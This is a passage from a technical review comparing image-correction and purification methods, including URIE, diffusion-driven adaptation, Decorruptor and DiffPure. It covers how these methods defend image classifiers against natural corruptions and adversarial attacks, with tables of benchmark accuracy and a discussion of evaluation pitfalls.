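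URIE is a small U-Net that outputs a whole picture. Most of its layers have two branches. One normalises each picture by its own statistics, which tends to remove an overall "style" such as a colour cast, while the other uses statistics from many pictures and keeps that information. A third part of the layer computes how much of each branch to use for each channel in each of 16 patches of the picture. The network can therefore correct different parts of a picture differently, for example when distant objects are foggier than near ones. When the network used only one kind of normalisation, the first worked better on noise and the second on blur and weather.

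For comparison, Son and colleagues trained the same network with a pixel-level loss. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. The four unseen corruption types are the extra ones in ImageNet-C.

| Enhancer | Clean | 15 types seen in training | 4 unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 40.6 | 49.1 |
| Same network, pixel-level loss | 66.7 | 44.5 | 49.3 |
| URIE | 72.9 | 55.1 | 56.5 |

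The classification loss raised accuracy on the seen corruption types by 14.5 points, while the pixel-level loss raised it by only 3.9, although URIE's images had about twice the pixel error. This is good evidence that training on the classifier's response also helps with natural corruptions, an effect that CorrGAN's test did not isolate.

Without a detector, correction is worthwhile only if damage is common enough. URIE gains 14.5 points on a seen corruption and loses 1.6 on a clean picture, so it raises average accuracy if more than about 10% of all pictures are damaged. For unseen corruptions, the threshold is about 18%. With the pixel-level loss, it is two thirds, even for corruptions the network trained on.

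A network that trains on labels might learn to recognise objects and encode the answer in the picture, as the Perturbation Generation Network may have done. URIE probably did not get most of its gains this way, because it also helped with other tasks. Without further training, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted photographs of 200 bird species from 49.5% to 64.7%. It also helped networks that locate or outline objects.

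URIE helped less with real haze than with synthetic corruptions. Son and colleagues used photographs of 20 kinds of object in real haze, and different photographs of the same kinds in clear air. ResNet-50 scored 57.0% on the hazy photographs and 97.9% on the clear ones. URIE raised the score on hazy photographs to 60.8%, while the version with the pixel-level loss lowered it to 53.4%. URIE thus closed about 9% of the gap between haze and clear air, compared with 43% of the accuracy lost to seen synthetic corruptions and 29% of that lost to unseen ones. The 9% is a rough figure because the two sets contain different photographs, but it suggests that success on synthetic fog is a poor guide to performance in real haze.

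In 2022, Patrick, Geyer and colleagues, in *Reconstructive Training for Real-World Robustness in Image Classification*, trained an autoencoder to minimise both a pixel-level loss and the loss of a frozen classifier. Despite the title, they tested it only on adversarial perturbations and left fog, frost and ImageNet-C to future work. In front of the classifier VGG19, the two versions of the autoencoder lowered accuracy on undamaged ImageNet pictures from 72.2% to 66.5% and 64.4%. Patrick and colleagues attribute this partly to the autoencoder's treating every picture as damaged. URIE may have lowered accuracy less because its training set included clean pictures.

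### Diffusion-driven adaptation

CorrGAN and URIE have to see corruptions in training. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, avoid this with a diffusion model. Their method, diffusion-driven adaptation or DDA, first adds enough Gaussian noise to the damaged picture to drown out much of the damage:

$$x_N=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_N}\,x'+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_N}\,n$$

where $n$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_N$ gets smaller as the number of steps $N$ increases. The model then removes the noise step by step. Since it has trained only on clean ImageNet pictures, the result should look like one.

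The choice of $N$ is difficult. Too little noise leaves the corruption in place, while too much erases the object, and the model may then generate a different one. DDA therefore guides each step with a blurred copy of the incoming picture. Let $\phi$ be a filter that shrinks a picture and enlarges it again, which keeps only the broad structure. At each step $t$, the model proposes a slightly cleaner picture $\hat x_{t-1}$ and estimates the final one, $\hat x_0$. DDA then adjusts the proposal:

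$$x_{t-1}=\hat x_{t-1}-w\,\nabla_{x_t}\left\|\phi(x')-\phi(\hat x_0)\right\|_2$$

with $w$ setting the strength of the guidance. At the end, the classifier labels both the original and the corrected picture, and DDA averages the two sets of probabilities. If the classifier is sure about one version and undecided about the other, the sure prediction usually wins.

Guidance made a large difference for some corruptions. Without the final averaging, guidance raised ResNet-50's accuracy on noisy pictures from 19.5% to 48.7%. On blurred pictures, it lowered accuracy from 13.9% to 12.0%, though it helped two newer classifiers.

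DDA handles fog and low contrast poorly. Without the final averaging, it sharply reduced accuracy on both. Fog changes the broad pattern of light and dark, which $\phi$ preserves, so the guidance pulls the picture back towards the fog. Averaging prevents the drop, mostly by letting the classifier rely on the uncorrected picture. DDA's correction therefore does little for fog, the corruption that motivated CorrGAN.

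### Faster editors

DDA took 13.5 seconds per picture on one graphics processor, which is too slow for use in a vehicle. A faster sampling method cut this to 2.4 seconds but lowered accuracy from 29.7% to 27.0%.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation*, replaced DDA's general model with Decorruptor, which is trained to edit images. It starts from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on a compressed version of the picture. They damaged ImageNet pictures with random combinations of standard distortions and blended in fractals and other patterns, then trained the model to restore the originals, always with the instruction "Clean the image". Like earlier methods, Decorruptor learns from pairs of damaged and clean images, but the damage is generic rather than the benchmark's own corruptions. The two kinds of damage still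 overlap somewhat, since the standard distortions include some blurring and changes in brightness and contrast.

The first version takes 20 steps. A second version learns to imitate it in four steps, which is fast enough to edit the same picture several times and average the predictions. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, a single fast edit gave 27.5% accuracy, compared with 30.5% for the 20-step version, but averaging over four fast edits gave 32.8%. The four edits took 0.14 seconds, compared with 19.5 seconds for DDA on the same hardware.

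The next table compares these methods by their average accuracy over the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C, at the highest severity. DiffPure is a diffusion purifier designed to defend against attacks. MEMO adjusts the classifier's weights instead of the picture, until the predictions for several altered copies of the picture are confident and agree. It then resets the weights. Swin and ConvNeXt are newer classifiers, each in a small (T) and a larger (B) size.

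| Classifier | Clean images | No correction | MEMO | DiffPure | DDA | Decorruptor, 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 18.7 | 24.7 | 16.8 | 29.7 | 34.2 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 33.1 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 40.0 | 41.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 | 39.3 | 37.8 | 28.8 | 44.2 | 45.2 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 | 40.5 | 37.0 | 28.9 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.9 | 45.6 | 45.8 | 32.7 | 49.4 | 49.8 |

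(URIE's 55.1% is not comparable with these figures. Its test pictures were evidently less damaged on average, since ResNet-50 scored 40.6% on them without any correction.)

DiffPure made all five classifiers worse, so a purifier that suits small perturbations can be unsuitable for large natural corruptions. DDA and Decorruptor helped all five, but the choice of classifier mattered more. ConvNeXt-B without correction scored 45.6%, well above ResNet-50 with the best corrector. The benefit of correction also shrinks as classifiers improve, from 15.5 points for ResNet-50 with Decorruptor to 4.2 for ConvNeXt-B.

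Diffusion methods remain in use, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also describes versions for three-dimensional scans. *SteeringTTA* (2025) steers the diffusion model with several of the frozen classifier's likely labels. This reduces the risk of reinforcing a wrong initial prediction, the main fault of the anti-adversary layer.

Diffusion methods are slow, so researchers often test them on few pictures, and small differences between the methods deserve caution. *SteeringTTA* used 100 pictures per corruption in each of five splits, and *Two Simple Principles for Diffusion-Based Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) used 512 per corruption. At an accuracy of 30%, a sample of 512 has a standard error of about two percentage points.

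### Unseen and mixed corruptions

Gao and colleagues and Oh and colleagues also tested their methods on ImageNet-C̄, a set of ten further corruption types that its designers chose to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, the usual benchmark. The table again gives percentage accuracy at the highest severity.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25.8 | 44.2 | 47.2 |
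| DiffPure | 19.8 | 28.5 | 32.1 |
| DDA | 29.4 | 43.8 | 46.3 |
| Decorruptor, 20 steps | 41.8 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Decorruptor, 4 fast edits | 47.1 | 55.8 | 58.6 |

DDA, which was trained without any corruptions, helped only ResNet-50. Decorruptor gained 11 to 21 points, more than on ImageNet-C, perhaps because the fractals and patterns used in its training happen to resemble some of these corruptions. The choice of training damage also affected results on ImageNet-C, where the 20-step version scored 30.5% after training on both pattern blending and standard distortions, 28.2% with pattern blending alone and 20.4% with standard distortions alone.

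"Mixed" corruptions can mean different types across a set of pictures, or several corruptions in one picture, such as fog with motion blur. Gao and colleagues mixed the types across pictures, so that a foggy picture might follow a noisy one. This makes no difference to DDA, which handles each picture separately, but it would matter for CorrGAN, whose noise classifier has to pick a generator each time, and for MimicGAN, which needs a batch with a single corruption. ImageNet-C hardly covers several corruptions in one picture, because each of its pictures has only one, apart from the light JPEG compression used to store them all. This is a serious gap in the evidence, since a camera on a moving vehicle in bad weather is likely to produce such combinations.

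### Updating or retraining the classifier

The alternative to correcting pictures is to change the classifier, for example by continually adjusting it during use. Tent, a standard method of this kind, adjusts a few normalisation parameters after each batch to make the classifier's predictions more confident, and never resets them. Gao and colleagues ran Tent on a stream of pictures that mixed all 15 types of corruption.

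| Method and data | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 18.7 | 33.1 | 39.3 |
| DDA, any order | 29.7 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Tent, 64 pictures at a time, classes shuffled | 3.9 | 44.1 | 51.9 |
| Tent, 64 pictures at a time, ordered by class | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Tent, one picture at a time, classes shuffled | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In good conditions Tent beat DDA on the two newer classifiers, by 7.7 points for ConvNeXt-T. But when the pictures arrived one at a time or in order of class, the classifier lost almost all its accuracy. A camera's feed is closer to the ordered case, because consecutive frames usually show the same objects. Tent updates the classifier to make its predictions more confident, even when they are wrong, and the mistakes accumulate because it never resets. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) still treats the choice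 between such updates and a fixed classifier as one that depends on the condition.

The two approaches can work together. When Oh and colleagues averaged in the predictions for pictures edited by Decorruptor, Tent's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 43.0% to 45.5%, and that of DeYO, a newer method of the same kind, from 48.6% to 49.5%. (Tent did far better here than in the mixed stream.)

The other way to handle corrupted pictures is to train a robust classifier before use. A fair comparison would train a corrector and a classifier on the same corrupted pictures. Son and colleagues did not compare URIE with a ResNet-50 retrained on URIE's 15 corruptions, and CorrGAN's test did not include a retrained classifier either. The available evidence is indirect. Oh and colleagues found that Decorruptor still improved accuracy when placed in front of a classifier trained with PixMix, which blends patterns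 into the training pictures. DDA, by contrast, lowered the same classifier's accuracy by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs. So correction can add to the benefit of robust training on natural corruptions, whereas the correctors Zhou and colleagues tested added almost nothing against adaptive attacks.

The retraining objective also matters. In *Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations*, Ravula, Jordan and colleagues (2021) trained a copy of CLIP's image encoder to map a heavily damaged picture to the features that the original encoder produces for the clean one. A simple classifier using these features beat a ResNet-101 trained on labeled pictures with the same damage, even when 90% of the pixels were missing. For some levels of damage, it did so with a tenth of the labels. Ravula and colleagues point out that CLIP's much larger training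 set explains part of the advantage, but the result also suggests that a defender who can retrain the network may not need to restore the picture.

### Correcting features inside the classifier

Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, apply the idea of a residual correction to the classifier's features. Their method, Drift-TTA, leaves the original weights alone and adds small trainable branches, called adapters, to many layers. Each adapter outputs a change to that layer's result. All of them start at zero, so the classifier initially behaves exactly as before. Let $h_l$ be the original network's average features after layer $l$, and $\tilde h_l$ those of the network with adapters. The two main parts of the loss are

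$$\sum_l w_l\left\|\tilde h_l(x')-h_l(x)\right\|_2^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_l w_l\left\|\tilde h_l(x)-h_l(x)\right\|_2^2$$

The first part moves the features of the damaged picture towards those of the clean one. The second part penalises any change to the features of a clean picture. CorrGAN's test left out this harm, and URIE reduced it but did not remove it. Both parts also compare the classifier's final scores. During use, the method quickly adjusts only the strength of each adapter for each batch, then resets it.

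A second version, for cases where no clean pictures are available, trains the adapters to turn a further damaged copy of a picture back into the damaged original. The change that undoes the added damage is meant to undo some of the original damage too.

Sabour and colleagues used a stricter test than most. For each of the 15 corruption types, they trained the adapters on the other 14 and tested them on the one left out. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier called ViT-B/16 at the highest corruption severity on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of a 100-class dataset. PEA, the strongest competing method, shifts features during use without training adapters.

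| Method | Average of 15 types | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.6 | 42.0 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 44.0 |
| Tent | 61.2 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| PEA | 75.7 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 86.4 |
| Drift-TTA, trained without clean pictures | 74.9 | 73.6 | 45.3 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Drift-TTA, trained with clean pictures | 78.2 | 77.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.1 |

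The version trained with clean pictures raised average accuracy by 16.6 points on corruptions absent from its training. The version trained without them did nearly as well on average but lowered accuracy on impulse noise by 8.8 points. The averages come from a single training run, and the better version was tested on 2,000 pictures, so its 2.5-point lead over PEA is not large.

Leaving out one type at a time is also an easier test for some corruptions than for others. When Gaussian noise is left out, training still includes shot noise and impulse noise, which look much like it. Fog and low contrast have fewer similar types among the 15. PEA, which needs no training on corruptions, did better than both versions of Drift-TTA on fog and on low contrast.

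## 2022–2026: diffusion purifiers and newer trained correctors

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which replaces the GANs of earlier purifiers with a diffusion model. Like Defense-GAN, DiffPure trains only on clean images and works with an unchanged classifier. It starts from the incoming picture instead of searching for a substitute, so it keeps much more of a varied photograph. The paper reported 70.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but the strictest later tests put it between 10% and 17%. DiffPure also lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C, though its designers had built it for attackers' changes, which are much fainter than the corruptions in that dataset.

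### Adding noise and removing it again

DiffPure first mixes Gaussian noise into the picture with the same formula as DDA, the method for natural corruptions. A chosen time $t^*$, between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost pure noise), sets the amount. DiffPure then runs the diffusion model backwards from $t^*$ to 0 in small steps. A step of length $h$ is roughly

$$x\leftarrow x+\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,h\left[x+2s_\theta(x,t)\right]+\sqrt{\beta(t)\,h}\;n_t$$

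where $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the first stage adds noise at time $t$. The trained network $s_\theta$ estimates the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable, which amounts to estimating the noise in it. Each step also adds a little fresh noise $n_t$, so two runs on the same picture give slightly different results.

Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of noisy clean pictures and noisy attacked pictures grow steadily closer as $t^*$ increases. They conclude that the noise "washes out" the attack, which is only partly true at $t^*=0.1$, the setting they used for CIFAR-10. The noise in each value has a standard deviation of about 41 grey levels out of 255, five times an attack budget of 8. But the attack changes a picture's 3,072 values in one coordinated pattern, and when the changes are added up along that pattern, the attack is still about ten times as large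 as the typical noise.

Someone who knew the clean picture and the pattern could therefore still detect the attack easily. The denoising network is given neither, and it should remove a faint, unnatural pattern along with the noise. The defence relies on this happening even when an attacker has chosen the pattern to make the network fail.

### How much noise to add

As in DDA, more noise hides more of the damage but also more of the picture. Nie and colleagues bound the distance between the purified picture $\hat x$ and the clean one. With high probability,

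$$\|\hat x-x\|\le\|\delta\|+C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}+C_2\gamma,\qquad \gamma=\tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(t)\,dt$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's perturbation and $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't depend on $t^*$. Without noise, $\gamma$ is zero and the whole attack remains. The other two terms grow with $t^*$. The bound is never smaller than $\|\delta\|$, so it limits the harm that purification can do but doesn't show that purification helps.

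The evidence that diffusion purification helps is experimental. *ADBM* (2024) re-evaluates DiffPure and shows the trade-off on CIFAR-10 images attacked with a budget of 8/255. In a model with 1,000 noise steps, 100 steps correspond to $t^*=0.1$.

| Noise steps | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 42.2 | 43.8 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 49.0 |

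Over this range, accuracy with the purifier rises by about 7 points under attack and falls by 4.5 points on clean pictures. But Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tried between 30 and 300 steps and found that accuracy under attack peaked at about 200.

The best setting also depends on the attack. In Nie and colleagues' tests, it was $t^*=0.075$ for attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel, 0.1 for attacks with a limit on Euclidean distance, and 0.15 for attacks that slightly bend the image. A defender who doesn't know what attack to expect has to guess the setting, as with the number of search steps in Defense-GAN.

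### The original results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 images per dataset. Because the defence is random, the attack averaged its gradients over 20 runs. The last column gives the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design in their comparison, excluding those trained on extra data.

| Dataset and budget | Classifier | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, adversarial training |
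|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.0 | 70.6 | 65.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.8 | 40.9 | 37.9 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.2 | 44.4 | 39.3 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.6 | 43.2 | 35.5 |

These were the first results in which purification matched adversarial training under attacks on the whole system. DiffPure also seemed to handle unfamiliar attacks much better than adversarial training did. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it scored 70.0% under the per-pixel attack, 70.9% under an attack limited by Euclidean distance and 55.0% under one that bends the image. A classifier trained against the per-pixel attack scored 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% on the same three attacks.

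Nie and colleagues wrote that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use. They also wrote that it cannot handle corruptions that change colour, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

### Better gradients

An adaptive attack requires the gradient of the whole system, and DiffPure's denoising can take 100 passes through a large network. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every pass, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to compute the gradient without storing those results. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of the numerical solver.

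Lee and Kim replaced the denoising process with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so they could backpropagate through it directly. With 200 attack steps, each averaging gradients over 20 random runs, projected gradient descent (PGD) reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.8%, compared with 74.4% when the gradients came from the adjoint method. AutoAttack, the standard test for ordinary classifiers, reduced accuracy only to 63.6% even with the better gradients, so it overestimated the robustness of this randomized defense.

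The correction was much smaller in other settings. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Lee and Kim measured 38.7% accuracy, about two points below the original figure, though they used 20 attack steps instead of 200. On CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean limit of 0.5 and a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16, DiffPure scored 83.0%, against 89.6% for the best adversarially trained classifier in their comparison.

Other researchers made exact gradients practical to compute by storing a few intermediate images and recomputing the rest when needed. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used this technique and found DiffPure weaker than its designers had claimed. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) reported errors in all the earlier implementations they examined. In some, for example, rounding made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the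 forward pass.

### One run or many

Most of these tests purified the final attacked image once and checked the label. An attacker who fails can often submit the same image again and get a different random run. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that testing a single run therefore understates the risk, so they counted the defence as broken if any of several runs gave a wrong label.

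The table traces the CIFAR-10 results for DiffPure, all at a budget of 8/255. "28" and "70" stand for WideResNet-28-10 and the larger WideResNet-70-16.

| Test | Gradients | Classifier | When the defence counts as successful | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint | 28 | one run is right | 70.6 |
| Lee and Kim | shortened process | 28 | one run is right | 46.8 |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | 28 | all 20 runs are right | 30.9 |
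| Wang, Fu and colleagues | inexact | 70 | all 10 runs are right | 22.7 |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | 70 | all 10 runs are right | 10.2–17.2 |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | 70 | most of 10 runs are right | 38.3–39.5 |

(The ranges cover three attacks. Kassis and colleagues used 256 pictures, so each figure has a standard error of two to three percentage points.)

Kassis and colleagues also measured 48.1% in the single-run test with exact gradients and only ten attack steps. This is close to Lee and Kim's figure, so most of the drop below 47% seems to come from counting several runs and attacking for longer, not from the last gradient improvements.

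Whether every run must be correct depends on the use. A login system can block someone after ten failed attempts, but a spam filter usually can't stop a sender from trying again. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how to treat randomness in these tests as still disputed. In a comparison with an adversarially trained classifier, the strict count seems fair to me only when the attacker can resubmit, while the majority count suits a system that classifies each picture several times before answering.

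### What randomness contributes

Taking a majority vote over several runs helps on pictures that the purifier usually gets right and makes things worse on those it usually gets wrong. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of mislabeling a certain attacked picture. The chance that eleven runs are all right is only 31%, but a majority vote over them would almost always be right. If the chance of a mistake is 60%, a single run is right 40% of the time and the vote only about 25%.

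Lee and Kim's results are consistent with this. Averaging 40 runs raised accuracy on clean images by 8.2 points at 200 noise steps but left accuracy under attack about the same. Kassis and colleagues' majority figures are much higher than their all-runs figures because the majority count is looser, so the gap does not show that a vote resists attacks better than a single run.

Randomness also makes attacks harder, because one perturbation has to succeed against many noise patterns. Nie and colleagues compared their denoising process with a version that adds no fresh noise after the first stage. Accuracy under attack was 70.6% with the fresh noise and 39.9% without it, but those figures come from the weaker attack, which may have been ineffective against the noise. In a similar comparison by Lee and Kim, accuracy was 44.8% with fresh noise and 37.2% without it at 100 noise steps, and 50.4%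 and 51.3% at 200. Fresh noise therefore seems to add much less robustness than the original experiment suggested.

Researchers disagree about how randomness affects attacks. Wang, Fu and colleagues think some runs are vulnerable and others are not, and that averaging gradients over both kinds misleads the attacker. Kassis and colleagues reply that an attack with accurate gradients changes how the denoiser behaves, so no fixed group of safe runs exists. Under the majority count, the specialised attack from *DiffHammer* beat the standard attack by only three pictures out of 256 on DiffPure, and did worse than it on another purifier. These results support Kassis and colleagues, at least for those two defences.

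Kassis and colleagues also tested smooth changes that affect many neighbouring pixels together, which random noise hides less well. They limited these changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of a per-pixel budget, so the results are not directly comparable with those for per-pixel attacks. Even with a majority vote, DiffPure's accuracy was at most 3.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. Placing DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not help; accuracy was 0.8%.

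### Guidance towards the incoming picture

GDMP, another diffusion purifier for attacked images, steers each denoising step towards the input image, as DDA does. Lee and Kim tested it on CIFAR-10 with two similarity measures, squared pixel error and structural similarity (SSIM).

| Guidance | Clean | Attack that skips the purifier's gradient | Attack through the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 75.2 | 38.4 |
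| Squared pixel error | 90.0 | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| SSIM | 93.8 | 74.0 | 6.9 |

Guidance raised accuracy on clean pictures but made the defence much weaker, presumably because it restores the attack along with the picture's detail. Accuracy under the attack in the middle column barely changed.

MimicDiffusion generates a picture from pure noise and uses the incoming picture only as a guide. Its designers reported 92.7% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues point out that the attacker's gradient has to pass through the guidance, and that common software omits the second derivatives this requires by default. When the attack used the correct gradients, accuracy was 25.8% by majority vote over 128 runs, and all 128 runs were right for only 2.7% of pictures.

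The same problem affects purifiers that optimise the picture directly. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, add a little noise to one copy of the picture and more to another, then denoise both. The lightly noised copy gives a detailed estimate $u_f$, which may still contain part of the attack, and the other gives a smoother estimate $u_c$. The method then moves the picture towards

$$u_c+\gamma\,(u_f-u_c)$$

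and repeats. (This $\gamma$ is a strength chosen by the defender.) If $\gamma$ is above 1, the target goes beyond the detailed estimate. TARO needs no attacked pictures for training, and Wesego and Rooshenas report better robustness than earlier purifiers under several adaptive attacks. They also found that attacks which don't differentiate properly through the repeated updates give severely inflated results, so figures for this family are only as good as the gradients behind them.

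### Class-discriminative denoising

Trained correctors also continued to develop. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, wanted to recover the attacker's perturbation as well as the original label, so that an investigator could work out what the attacker had tried to do. Let $h(x')=x'+r(x')$ again be the corrected picture. Their network minimises

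$$\|h(x')-x\|_1+\lambda\left[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(h(x')),f(x)\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x-r(x')),f(x')\big)\right]$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of disagreement between two sets of class probabilities, and $\lambda=0.025$. The first term is an ordinary pixel-level loss. The next one asks the classifier to treat the corrected picture like the clean one. The last one takes the perturbation that the corrector claims to have removed, adds it to the clean picture and checks that it fools the classifier in the same way as the real attack.

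That last term discourages helpful additions like those the guided denoiser seemed to make, which would spoil an estimate of the attack.

Gong and colleagues trained on ImageNet pictures altered by three attacks, the fast gradient sign method, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, which were computed on five classifiers. The loss used predictions from only one classifier, VGG19. They also trained on cropped and recombined pictures, but left a picture out of the loss's prediction terms if cropping or recombining had changed the classifier's label. The table compares three losses. Its "recovered" rows give the percentage of pictures for which the classifier returned its original label, whether or not that label was correct.

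| | Pixel-level only | Pixels and clean prediction | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error, familiar attacks | 9.3 | 19.2 | 13.0 |
| Recovered, familiar attacks | 42.8 | 86.6 | 85.7 |
| Recovered, AutoAttack (unseen) | 84.7 | 92.6 | 94.6 |
| Recovered, feature attack (unseen) | 82.9 | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| Recovered, adaptive attack | 33.2 | 27.3 | 36.3 |

The pixel-level corrector again had the smallest pixel error and recovered the fewest labels on familiar attacks. Adding the last term barely changed the share of labels recovered but reduced the pixel error by about a third compared with the middle column. The estimated perturbation also reproduced the attack's effect in 80.4% of cases, up from 72.5%.

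The unseen attacks seem easier than the familiar ones, probably because their perturbations were smaller. The adaptive test used PGD on the corrector and classifier together, with a budget of 20/255. An attack that large should bring an undefended classifier close to 0% accuracy, and the guided denoiser fell to 0% at 4/255. The 36.3% may therefore reflect a weak attack, but even if it is accurate, it is less than half the rate on familiar attacks.

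### The inverse-perturbation GAN

In April 2023, the Chinese journal *Acta Electronica Sinica* published a corrector called IP-GAN. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Defense Method Based on Inverse Perturbation Fusing Generative Adversarial Network*, train a generator to output an estimate of the attacker's perturbation, $p(x')$, which the defence subtracts from the picture. In the notation used here, $r(x')=-p(x')$. The generator's loss is

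$$a\,\mathcal{L}_{GAN}+b\,L\big(x'-p(x'),y\big)+c\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(p(x'),\delta\big)$$

with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$. A discriminator supplies the first term. The second is the fixed classifier's loss for the true label, and the third is the mean squared error between the estimated and the real perturbation. Since $x'-p(x')-x=\delta-p(x')$, the third term equals the usual pixel-level loss on the corrected picture. IP-GAN is thus close to CorrGAN, but it uses the classifier's final answer where CorrGAN uses hidden features.

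Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested IP-GAN on MNIST and on ten ImageNet classes with 1,300 pictures each. They measured the share of attacked pictures that had fooled the classifier but that it labeled correctly after the correction. On MNIST, this share was between 94.6% and 98.9%. On the ImageNet classes, it depended on the classifier and the kind of attack.

| Classifier | Gradient-based attacks: APE-GAN | Gradient-based attacks: IP-GAN | Optimisation-based attacks: APE-GAN | Optimisation-based attacks: IP-GAN |
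|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.1 | 86.5 | 73.9 | 98.0 |
| VGG-19 | 57.9 | 87.2 | 49.3 | 96.4 |
| Inception v3 | 51.8 | 95.3 | 70.9 | 90.3 |

UIPD, another defence in the comparison, adds the same correction to every picture. It reached 59.9% on VGG-19 under gradient-based attacks, so fitting the correction to each picture helped a great deal.

Because of how the test images were selected, the results don't show whether the method harms images that the classifier had already labeled correctly. CorrGAN's test has the same problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues list better handling of clean images as future work. Since there are only ten classes and the loss uses the true labels, the generator may have learned to recognize the objects itself, as may the Perturbation Generation Network. The paper reports no adaptive attacks or running times.

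### Image-to-image translation

Image-to-image translation turns one kind of picture into another, such as a map into an aerial photograph. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, treat attacked and clean pictures as the two kinds. Their generator is a U-Net with extra residual blocks, and it outputs a whole picture. The discriminator judges small patches separately, which tells the generator which parts look unnatural. The generator's loss is

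$$\mathcal{L}_{GAN}+100\,\|h(x')-x\|_1+\sum_k a_k\left\|V_k(h(x'))-V_k(x)\right\|_1$$

where $V_k$ is layer $k$ of a fixed VGG19 network. The last term is a feature-level loss, but its features come from VGG19 and not from the classifier under attack, so the same corrector can serve several classifiers. (The paper's step-by-step listing compares the output's features with those of the attacked picture, which would reward the network for keeping the attack. The formula, which uses the clean picture, is presumably the correct one.)

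The training attacks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 were the fast gradient sign method, PGD and Carlini–Wagner. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under these attacks and the processing time per image.

| | One-step | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 | – |
| Defense-GAN | 9.6 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 3,750 ms |
| Image-to-image translation | 94.6 | 92.9 | 91.6 | 3.5 ms |

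The speed is a clear advantage, but the accuracies need explaining. The classifier labels only 89.6% of clean pictures correctly, so a corrector that recovered every original prediction would also score 89.6%, not 94.6%. The attacks may have left traces of the true label in the pictures, or the corrector may have made the attacked pictures easier to classify than the originals.

The strength of the attacks is also unclear. The paper gives a PGD budget of 0.3, which would be 76 grey levels out of 255, but its image-quality figures imply a typical change of about 11 grey levels on CIFAR-10.

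For ImageNet, Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained the corrector on six attacks, with a budget of 16/255 for those that had a per-pixel limit, and added a seventh, DeepFool, at test time. They report that the corrector raised accuracy under attack from near zero to 72% on average. On clean pictures, the three classifiers scored 76.1%, 62.4% and 76.5% with the corrector. The attacks targeted only the classifiers, so these results are little evidence of how well the corrector would work against an attacker who knows about it.

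### Purifiers that need only a few steps

Distillation combines the two approaches by training a fast network to imitate a slow diffusion model. A consistency model is a network $C$ that takes a picture from any point on a denoising path and outputs the picture at the end of that path. Training therefore makes its outputs agree for neighbouring points on the same path:

$$C(x_{t+1},t+1)\approx C(x_t,t),\qquad C(x_0,0)=x_0$$

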